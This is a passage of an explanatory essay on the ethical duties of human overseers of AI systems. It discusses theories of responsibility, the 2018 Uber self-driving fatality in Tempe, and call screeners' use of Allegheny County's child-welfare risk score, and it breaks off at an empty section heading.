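# The ethical duties of people who oversee AI decisions

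## What overseers of AI do and what makes them responsible

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch an AI system at work and step in when it errs or causes harm. These people are called overseers, and those who check single outputs, before or after they take effect, are called reviewers. Two organisations are usually involved as well: the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. Governments rely on human oversight a good deal. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites Ben Green's survey of 41 policy documents, which found calls to limit fully automated decisions and to keep room for human discretion. The ethical questions concern what overseers owe to the people the system affects, when others can fairly blame overseers, and what their organisations owe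 them.

In an invented case, a recruiter at a logistics company has 300 applicants for a warehouse manager job. Each has recorded video answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the answers, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and puts the top fifteen on a shortlist. The recruiter has four hours to check the results before the company sends invitations and rejections. One man, who has run a warehouse for nine years, scores 31, near the bottom. English is his second language, and he recorded his answers over a bad connection. The recruiter approves the shortlist, and the company rejects him. Whether she did anything wrong depends on details not yet given.

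### What the job consists of

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an adequate level. The definition grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Overseers monitor the system's operation and outputs, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight succeeds when it makes harms less likely and less severe. Because oversight must be deliberate, somebody has to assign the role, train the person for it and give it a place in the organisation. A colleague who happens to notice an odd score on the recruiter's screen may have a duty to mention it, but she is not an overseer.

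Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, a term from the psychology of perception for picking out meaningful cues from background noise. An overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants action. Monitoring can fail because a cue is missing (the recruiter sees the score of 31 but no transcript), because she overlooks a cue on her screen, or because she misreads it and takes a garbled transcript for a rambling applicant. An overseer can intervene by overriding the system's recommendation, halting the process, flagging a case, passing it upwards or, with the right skills, retraining the model. All of these require authority and competence, and they have to be feasible when they are needed.

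One person rarely does all of this. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers and illustrate them with a hiring system much like the recruiter's. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs. A hiring manager judges whether each applicant's score is an adequate basis for a decision. When a warning tool shows her poor audio and high transcription error, she can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs. A technician tracks fairness metrics and shifts in the ratings of different groups, and can stop the scoring module. Compliance oversight checks that the organisation follows law and policy. A compliance officer decides whether a reported problem is really about fairness, and can also stop the module.

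People in different layers see different things. If the software takes a few points off every applicant with an accent, no single score will look wrong to the recruiter, but the technician's dashboard may show the gap clearly. The technician, however, will never learn that the man with a score of 31 has nine years' experience. The arrangement therefore depends on people passing information across the layers and on each of them knowing their own duties. When Gaube and colleagues wrote out the roles for the hiring case, they found a risk of diffused responsibility, in which two formally designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

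### Why watching fails

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence. People use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a phrase Sterz and colleagues take from the older literature. This behavior is partly rational. If the software has been right two hundred times, a sensible person will spend less time checking it and more time on other work. When nothing bad happens for a while, the habit becomes what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness".

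Seeing the AI's output first also biases an overseer's judgment. A judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant becomes more likely to find the risk high, because she anchors on the score and pays more attention to evidence that agrees with it. A recruiter who sees a low score of 31 before she plays a candidate's recording will probably judge the candidate to be weaker. One remedy is to have her watch the recording before she sees the score. Sterz and colleagues report that forcing people to think through a case themselves seems to partly counter the effect, and that people then like the system less.

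People are also bad at sustaining attention on a process that gives them nothing to do. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. Oversight is also difficult when there is too much to check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check a language model's grades for 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred using what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to look for undeserved points, or concentrating on borderline answers. These are impressions from four small groups, so they are weak evidence about which approach catches more errors.

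Telling overseers to be more suspicious does not solve the problem either. People who trust themselves too much override correct outputs, and Gaube and colleagues note that oversight can itself introduce errors and biases. The research as a whole is mixed. Human operators have caught serious machine errors, and training that exposes people to deliberate system failures can help them spot failures later, but the gains are inconsistent across studies. Some critics suspect that oversight mainly serves to make flawed systems look acceptable. Relying on AI also slowly erodes the skill that oversight depends on. A recruiter who lets software assess candidates for three years, for example, gets less practice at assessing them herself.

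If conscientious people predictably stop noticing errors under certain working conditions, whoever sets those conditions is in effect deciding how many errors get through. An employer who rewards a recruiter for speed has made such a decision, even if he doesn't think of it that way.

### Looking forward and looking back

Philosophers use the word "responsibility" for two things, one that applies before a harmful event and one that applies after it. The first, forward-looking responsibility, is an obligation to guard against some type of harm, and people usually have it because of a role. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a driver, who must guard against collisions, and a surgeon, who must guard against injury during an operation. These obligations don't need to be written into a contract.

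Backward-looking responsibility applies after harm has occurred, and it takes several forms. Blame means resentment or condemnation, and it is fair only if the person was at fault. Liability is the legal obligation to pay or face punishment. Answerability is the duty to explain what happened, and justify it, to those with the standing to ask.

Baum and colleagues take from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff the principle that backward-looking responsibility depends on forward-looking responsibility, meaning that a person's obligations in a role determine what others can later hold them accountable for. An assessment of the recruiter's responsibility therefore starts with the moral duties of her role. If she was supposed to make sure that each score gave a fair basis for a decision, the rejected man can put his complaint to her. But if she only had to confirm that the shortlist held fifteen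 names and no duplicates, his complaint belongs with whoever designed such a limited role.

Someone who is answerable for a decision is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse it. The recruiter could justify the rejection by explaining that she listened to the recording, that the man had misunderstood most of the questions, and that the low score was about right. Or she could excuse it by conceding that the rejection was unfair but pointing out that her screen showed no warning and that she had no reasonable way to know.

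### When blame is fair

Most accounts of moral responsibility require control and knowledge. People are responsible for a bad outcome only if their actions contributed to it and they understood their situation well enough. People's sense of their own responsibility seems to depend on the same things. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on the oversight of a drone, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash, than participants who had one. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, which can differ from how responsible they are. For example, a recruiter may feel like a bystander despite having had the power to act.

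Sterz and colleagues refine the two conditions into four. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and they argue that a person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to do this.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a broken stop button or a procedure in which nobody considers the human's input. If the recruiter can move applicants onto the shortlist, but the software sent the rejections before she sat down, her override is a pseudo-option. If she can hold the rejections back for a day, but doing so would anger her manager, she has causal power because the option is real, though unattractive.

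Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognize that a risk exists and which action would reduce it. It doesn't require perfect knowledge. If the recruiter's screen shows only "31", she cannot tell from it that the transcription failed. If it also shows that the software got every third word wrong, she knows enough. A harder case lies in between, when she could open the recording with one click but doesn't. Not knowing something she could easily have found out is a poor excuse, but how poor depends on the time she had. Four hours for 300 applicants gives her 48 seconds each.

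The recruiter has self-control if she can decide on any course open to her and carry it through. She loses it when she is severely short of sleep or when the work is so dull that she can't keep paying attention. At 48 seconds an applicant, she probably has enough self-control for the first fifty, but it is doubtful whether she has enough for the last fifty. The man with a score of 31 may have been in either group.

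An overseer has fitting intentions when she wants to reduce the risks while giving other interests their due. Sterz and colleagues give the example of hiring, where one person may have to both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct an unfair result is to invite someone who appears weaker, the two tasks conflict, and the overseer may put the second first. She may also let a doubtful output stand if she has to file a report on every override and expects to have trouble explaining herself.

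On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, but effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. A recruiter who had a working override, knew that the transcript was worthless and was wide awake, but could not be bothered to intervene, is therefore responsible for the rejection despite being an ineffective overseer. A recruiter who cared a great deal but had no working override is also ineffective, but she is not responsible. Blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone, Madeleine Elish's term for a human who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Several people can meet the conditions at once, so the manager who set the four-hour limit is not excused just because somebody else clicked "approve".

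The test's weak point is its vagueness. Sterz and colleagues deliberately left words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" open, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of control, and they chose not to specify how much effectiveness is enough. That is defensible in a general theory, but in a dispute over one rejected applicant, the two sides are likely to disagree about that threshold. Gaube and colleagues build on the same conditions, but this is weaker support than it looks because Markus Langer and Kevin Baum worked on both papers.

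### The responsibility gap

Suppose everyone did what they should. The recruiter had time and used it, the technician's figures looked normal, and the provider had tested the transcription, but the man still lost his chance because the software had picked up an association that nobody had thought to look for. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines create a new problem of this kind. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that neither can predict, even in principle, how a learning machine will behave, so it would be wrong to hold them responsible for its behaviour. Society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face harms for which no one is responsible under traditional ideas of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral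 Responsibility* presents his point as a matter of degree: the less people can control or intervene in a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

The argument moves rather quickly from unpredictable outputs to unforeseeable harms. Although nobody could have predicted the figure of 31, anyone who knows about speech recognition could have predicted that bad audio and unfamiliar accents would produce some unfair scores. Gaube and colleagues list this among the known limitations of the system in their hiring example. People often guard against a type of harm without foreseeing the particular instance, as careful drivers do. The gap is therefore much smaller for systems that fail in familiar ways, but it remains, at least for blame, when a system fails in a way nobody had reason to imagine.

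### Meaningful human control

One response is to design systems and organisations to prevent the gap. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that people can keep meaningful control over a system without steering it from moment to moment, provided two conditions hold. As Baum and colleagues explain them, the tracking condition requires that the system would behave differently if the relevant reasons of the relevant people were different. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

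The recruiter's software does badly on both tracking and tracing. The company's reason for inviting someone is that he can run a warehouse, but the score tracks microphone quality. The man's score might barely change without his nine years of experience, but it would rise if he had a better microphone. Tracing also fails if the recruiter cannot tell what the score depends on, because the engineers who can tell have no part in the company's hiring.

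A system can also track the immediate reasons for an action but fail to track the broader aims behind it. Baum and colleagues summarise later work in which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a self-driving car that responds well to each reason to slow down or merge but fails to follow the driver's wider plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a hiring tool could rank each set of answers sensibly while its shortlists over a year went against the company's commitment to equal treatment. A recruiter who checks one score at a time would be unlikely to notice.

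The most serious objection comes from Herman Veluwenkamp, who is otherwise sympathetic to the framework. He argues that a system should track good reasons, not just whatever motivates the people in charge. Otherwise a company that wanted to hire only native speakers could claim meaningful control over software that selected only them. But good reasons may be reasons for everybody. If fairness to applicants is a reason for anyone to act, then software that tracks it tracks no particular person's reasons, and tracking cannot show who is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that roles tie reasons to particular people, so fairness to these applicants is the recruiter's concern because she is the recruiter. The reply seems right, but they accept that it limits the theory to cases in which somebody occupies such a role. Tracking therefore cannot show who is responsible when a deployer has assigned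 nobody to one.

### Answering without fault

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), denies that there is a gap. He begins with a case from Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but most people would be appalled if he called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him. The child's parents can demand that he account for what happened, and he owes them a reply, even if he can only say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, where "strict" means that fault is not required. A person is answerable in this sense if they caused some harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

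Kiener's argument draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner. Someone who has good reason to take the children to the beach today but fails to do so still has a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow, making it up to them or at least apologising. In the same way, the driver's reason not to hit anyone remains after the accident, and the next best thing now includes answering to the family, since dismissing them would add disrespect to the harm. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases but says the argument is not conclusive. He has since made the idea the centre of a book (Kiener, 2025).

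Strict answerability is less demanding than strict liability in law, under which people are liable even if they prove they took care. A driver or recruiter who can show due care avoids blame but still has to give an explanation. The careful recruiter would owe the rejected man an account of what the software did, what she checked and why she missed the problem. Other people would be answerable too. Kiener lists the engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users who may all play a part in an accident with a self-driving vehicle, and he concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, add that sharing responsibility does not reduce it, so the provider's duty to answer takes nothing away from the recruiter's. They think the remaining problem of deciding who should answer first, and for what, is tractable, though an applicant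 who receives several apologies but no explanation might disagree.

David Shoemaker denies that the blameless driver is answerable for hitting a pedestrian. On his view, people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver endorses no reason for hitting pedestrians and has no habit to correct. Shoemaker adds that answerability requires an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what one does, and the driver had none. Kiener replies that the opportunity can come earlier. The driver had many chances beforehand to take precautions, and each precaution was a response to the reasons against running someone over.

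For overseers, the strength of this answer depends on what chances they had to act earlier. A recruiter who could have asked for transcripts a month ago had such a chance. But a recruiter whose approval changes nothing did not cause the rejection, so she does not meet Kiener's condition. He offers the condition as sufficient, not necessary, so she could still be responsible on other grounds. She might, for example, have to answer for putting her name to a check she knew was meaningless.

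### The duties of the role

An overseer in this sense has at least six duties, some of which are much harder to fulfil than to state. The most basic is to watch closely enough to notice when something goes wrong, and to speak up when working conditions make that impossible. Another is to assess doubtful outputs, especially in edge cases, which the system was not built or trained for or on which its rules give no clear answer. For example, when an experienced manager's recording is garbled, the recruiter has a duty to form her own view of him rather than defer to his score. She also has a duty to guard against discrimination, both by the software and by herself, since a human who corrects a biased score can introduce her own bias.

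The other three duties concern the organisation around her. If she has no time to look and no power to change the result, she should refuse to certify a review that did not take place. Refusing may have serious consequences for her, which is one reason the deployer owes her adequate time, training and authority, as the EU's AI Act partly requires. If she finds a fault she cannot fix, she should escalate it to someone in the company with more authority. If escalation fails, or the harm is serious enough, she may have to report it externally to a regulator, the police, the public or the people affected. The literature on effective oversight is least helpful on this last duty. In the hiring example of Gaube and colleagues, reports go only from one layer of oversight to another, and none goes to the man whose interview the software failed to transcribe.

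## The fatal Uber test drive in Tempe and the duty to watch

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and the driving system and to take over in an emergency, but she spent most of the last six seconds looking down. She was not fulfilling an overseer's most basic duty, which is to watch. But Uber had arranged the job so that a pedestrian's life could depend on one person's attention, and it had good reason to expect that attention to lapse.

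The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its account of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The agency looks for causes and does not assign blame, so its findings establish much of what happened but not who was at fault.

### The last six seconds

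Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental driving system. The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the limit, on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. Investigators reconstructed the sequence from the car's data and a camera pointed at the operator.

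| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object, either standing still or driving along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, at first standing still, then travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
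| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path; holds back braking | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Has not yet taken control |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |

The car was doing 39 mph when it hit Herzberg. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

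The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to handle pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The omission was odd because Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators routinely met jaywalkers, and the company used motorised dummies to train operators to deal with them.

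The braking had a similar gap. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when avoiding a collision required hard braking (a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or about 0.7 g), the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If braking within the limit could still prevent a crash after that, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, but it would not brake hard just to soften the impact. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it.

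Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated twenty variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in seventeen and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the results probably overstate the system's performance. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, restaged the crash with a dummy on a closed course, the standard Volvo also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

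### What Vasquez was doing

Before the car left Uber's garage, Vasquez took her phone out of a backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console. Her account streamed a television show from 9.16 p.m. until 9.59 p.m., which covered the whole trip. NTSB investigators calculated that she looked down towards the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. On an earlier loop, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where she would later hit Herzberg.

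The phone was outside the camera's view. Vasquez told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet operators used to report problems to Uber, but the tablet had recorded no interaction at that time. The NTSB concluded that she had been looking at the phone.

The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, as Herzberg was entering the lane beside it. Full braking at any point in the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car before it reached her. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

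### How Uber weakened the watch

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's failings as contributing causes: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention when a system rarely fails. It added that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona had supervised automated vehicle testing too loosely.

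When Vasquez began her training, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat beside them with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. In the autumn of 2017 Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It said that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to run more cars. But the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had nobody next to her to spot what she missed. A colleague in the passenger seat would also have discouraged her from streaming a television show. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, the self-driving company affiliated with General Motors, used two people in each car.

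Uber could still have checked on its operators through the cameras in the cars. Supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely looked at the recordings, and Uber said that its spot-checks usually followed a report of a possible infraction. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught eighteen operators breaking its phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber therefore knew that operators were using their phones, and it removed the second person from the cars during the same period. It gave Vasquez a performance award in the last quarter of 2017, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed a recording of her.

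### The manager who raised the alarm

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's testing group, warned the unit's leaders that the software was dangerous and that operators were badly trained and kept their jobs despite repeated mistakes, Efrati reported in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. He emailed the warning to the head of the unit, Eric Meyhofer, and to other executives and lawyers, according to MyJoyOnline. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he also asked Uber to put a second person back in every car.

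One of Miller's claims is hard to assess. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes him as writing that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". But according to the NTSB's summary, Uber's records contained only 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about eighteen months, and in most of them another vehicle had hit Uber's. Miller may have been counting all damage, including from manual driving. His complaints about training and supervision are easier to believe, since the NTSB later found serious weaknesses in how Uber supervised its operators.

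Miller did what a systemic overseer should do. He noticed a pattern across many drives that no single operator could see, and he escalated it to people with the authority to act. Uber still had one operator in each car when Herzberg died five days later. Uber could not have retrained its workforce in five days, but it could presumably have stopped all its road tests the day after the email, as it did the day after the crash. Miller left the company that month. The news site The Information published his email in December 2018, as SiliconANGLE reported. Uber responded that its team was focused on returning to the road safely, according to MyJoyOnline.

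### Who faced punishment

In September 2020 an Arizona prosecutor charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. According to ABC15, the court would reclassify the offence as a misdemeanour under the plea agreement if she met the terms of her probation.

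Uber faced no criminal charge. Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state eight days after the crash, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and laid Vasquez off. The NTSB's only recommendation to Uber was to finish setting up a safety management system. According to Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020), street-safety advocates objected that the prosecution left out Vasquez's employer, the carmaker and the people who had designed a dangerous road.

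### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

Madeleine Elish took the metaphor of the "moral crumple zone" from car design. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which shields the technology and the organisation behind it. Vasquez seems to fit this part of the description, since she alone was prosecuted for a crash to which Uber's decisions had contributed. But the term applies to people who had little power to prevent the failure, and it is doubtful that this was true of her.

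She had causal power, because touching the brake or the steering wheel would have given her control at once, and two to four seconds was probably long enough. She also had most of the knowledge she needed. She had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and her training had covered jaywalkers and the system's limitations. She did not know Herzberg was in the road, but she could have found out by looking up.

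It is harder to say whether she had self-control, because people tend to watch a machine less closely the more reliable it is. The NTSB seemed to excuse her when it called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", but it also described one of her long glances as "deliberate engagement in visual distraction", which sounds like an accusation. Visual Expert, an analyst's website, argues that the agency contradicted itself by stressing how poorly people supervise self-driving cars and then concluding that Vasquez caused the crash. But the two claims are compatible. Employers should guard against predictable errors, even though a person who makes one may still have been able to avoid it.

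The limits of attention are a good excuse for letting one's mind wander, but a weaker one for streaming a television show. Vasquez started the stream before the car reached public roads, so that evening's monotony cannot explain her decision. Tiredness doesn't seem to have played a part either, since she had been on duty at the wheel for about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. She knew the rule against phones, and Uber treated breaking it as a ground for dismissal. *I'm the Operator*, True Story Award's reprint of a WIRED feature, reports that Uber had even hung a poster in the garage that showed a driver staring at a phone and warned "It Can Wait".

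The best argument in her favor is that the job itself led to her decision to look away. After dozens of uneventful trips, with nobody beside her and nobody checking the recordings, looking away may have come to seem harmless. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, made a similar point in a separate statement, attributing her conduct to automation complacency and using the same phrase for the managers who had removed the second operator because everything was going so well. The managers made their mistake at a desk, with time to think and records of operators breaking the phone rule.

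How far this argument excuses her depends partly on how many of the other operators also used their phones. If nearly all of them did, the working conditions explain her phone use far more than her character does. Uber checked on its operators too rarely for anyone to know how many did.

On the evidence available, Vasquez was at fault for choosing to look away, and the pressures of the job reduce her blame without removing it. But she had no say in how the software classified pedestrians, when the car braked automatically or how many people sat in it. She was not a crumple zone for the failure to stop for Herzberg, because she could have prevented it. But she had almost no power to prevent the wider failure, a test programme in which one distracted person was enough to cause a death. Convicting her may have been fair, but it did not settle what Uber's managers were responsible for.

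The changes Uber made afterwards undercut any claim that it had no alternative. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when an operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. These measures cost money, and Uber was by then testing only on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. But within nine months of the crash, Uber had also changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo so that the factory emergency braking, supposedly incompatible with Uber's own system, could stay on.

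### When the system limits the overseer's choices

Another way to protect the public from an overseer's mistakes is to let software rule out dangerous actions. This may make the system safer, but it also gives the overseer less control, which may reduce her responsibility. *Don't blame me*, the drone experiment of 2026, tested whether people feel less responsible in this situation.

The researchers recruited 280 people online and kept 274 after removing unusable data. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone in flight. After thirty seconds, an alarm signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left all six actions available or greyed out all but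 four, two or one. In the first nine rounds, it never removed the correct action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would have a failure to judge. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. The groups that had a choice did not differ significantly from one another. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups either. The paper is inconsistent about ratings of the AI system's responsibility. According to its summary, these did not change, but its results include a significant difference between people with one action and people with six.

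The effect on safety followed the same pattern. People with one available action decided better and faster than everyone else, but narrowing the list from six actions to four or two did not detectably improve decisions. So in this task the restriction helped only when the human could do nothing but accept or reject the system's proposal. Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. An organisation that improves safety this way should ask what the overseer is still there for, and should not present her as the person who decided.

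More worryingly, if people feel about as responsible with two options as with six, a designer could add a useless second button and keep overseers feeling responsible for outcomes they cannot change. The researchers warn against such pseudo-choices. But their participants were novices in a simulation where nobody could get hurt, so trained overseers might react differently.

The experiment provides little evidence about the attention problem in Tempe, because its participants watched short clips and heard an alarm ten seconds before they had to choose. Vasquez was fully free to act, but she had to notice the danger herself after 39 minutes on the road.

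## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County and the handling of doubtful cases

When someone reports a neglected child to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software gives the people who answer it a score for the risk that a court will later remove the child from home. They have to decide how far to rely on the score, and they can't check the danger directly, as a safety driver can by looking at the road. If they wrongly dismiss a high score, a child may stay in danger, and if they wrongly follow one, an investigator will question a family that has done nothing wrong. Overseers have a duty to use their own judgement on doubtful cases, but an override can also express only a preference, and it takes some work to distinguish judgement from preference.

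### How the tool works

The county, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. A case begins when someone, such as a teacher or a relative, reports a concern. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that state staff sort the reports into two legal categories. Reports of what state law defines as abuse always lead to an investigation. The rest, mostly allegations of neglect, go to the county's call screeners, who recommend whether to investigate. The tool affects only these discretionary reports.

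The screener questions the caller, identifies the adults and children involved, and looks them up in the county's data warehouse, which holds records from child welfare, the courts and other public services. She then runs the tool, which uses a statistical model to combine hundreds of items from these records into a score from 1 to 20. A score of 20 means roughly the top 5 percent of predicted risk. If the report concerns several children, she sees the highest score among them. A supervisor then reviews the file and makes the final decision.

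Some scores trigger a default decision about whether to investigate (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). If the score is 18 or higher and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, she sees "low-risk protocol" and the software selects no investigation. Supervisors can override both defaults and, according to the department, regularly do. The investigator never sees the score, so it cannot influence her view of the family.

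The county has revised the tool several times. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the county dropped this because a repeat report need not indicate serious harm. The second version, introduced in late 2018, stopped using records of public assistance and added broad categories of allegation. The county has since published figures from a third version, and its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the tool as in use. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026) reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination, open since 2022, had produced no public findings by July 2026. The account is self-published and openly critical, so this claim needs official confirmation.

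### What the records leave out

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They sat beside the screeners during 32 calls, asked them to think aloud as they made recommendations, and questioned them afterwards.

The screeners often had information that was missing from the score. In one case the score seemed high mainly because the data included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the staff overrode it. In another the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative who did not appear in the data, and the staff chose to investigate. Screeners also considered why people were calling. Parents in a custody fight sometimes report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score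 even when the child is in no danger.

The tool can draw on hundreds of items in the records for every family, more than any screener could read and weigh. The county makes more than 80 of these decisions a day. According to the department, before the county had the tool, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. The department measured risk with the tool's own scores, which makes the tool look better, but such large numbers are hard to explain by good judgement alone.

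The county deliberately told screeners little about the tool, fearing that they would manipulate the data to get the scores they wanted. Screeners taught themselves by betting on what a family's score would be, and sometimes by running the tool twice, with and without a certain relative, to see how much the score changed. Most still could not say which data it used. This matters ethically because a screener who doesn't know what went into a score can't easily tell whether overriding it corrects a mistake.

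### Whether screeners catch wrong scores

Soon after the tool was introduced, a technical fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so a parent with a long history could look like one with none. This gave researchers an unusual chance to study how screeners responded to wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones screeners saw. Their data covered 11,802 discretionary reports from 2015 to 2017, including some from before the tool was in use. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but a few were far off.

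Screeners did well when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low and for only 15 percent of the rest, so the screeners seem to have picked out families with real problems.

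Screeners did less well when a score was too high. Outside the top band, the researchers found no clear sign that screeners allowed for inflated scores. At the time, a score of 18 or more for the risk of removal made an investigation mandatory unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Staff investigated 66 percent of all reports flagged this way and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. Their discretion therefore protected children from missed danger more than it protected families from needless investigation.

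The screeners may not have noticed the fault, because someone who has listened to the caller and read the file can reach the right decision without suspecting that the number on the screen is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners benefited from still being able to consult the original records and from having learned the job before the tool existed. The second advantage is temporary, and by the time Kawakami and colleagues visited, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool.

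### Whether discretion makes screening fairer

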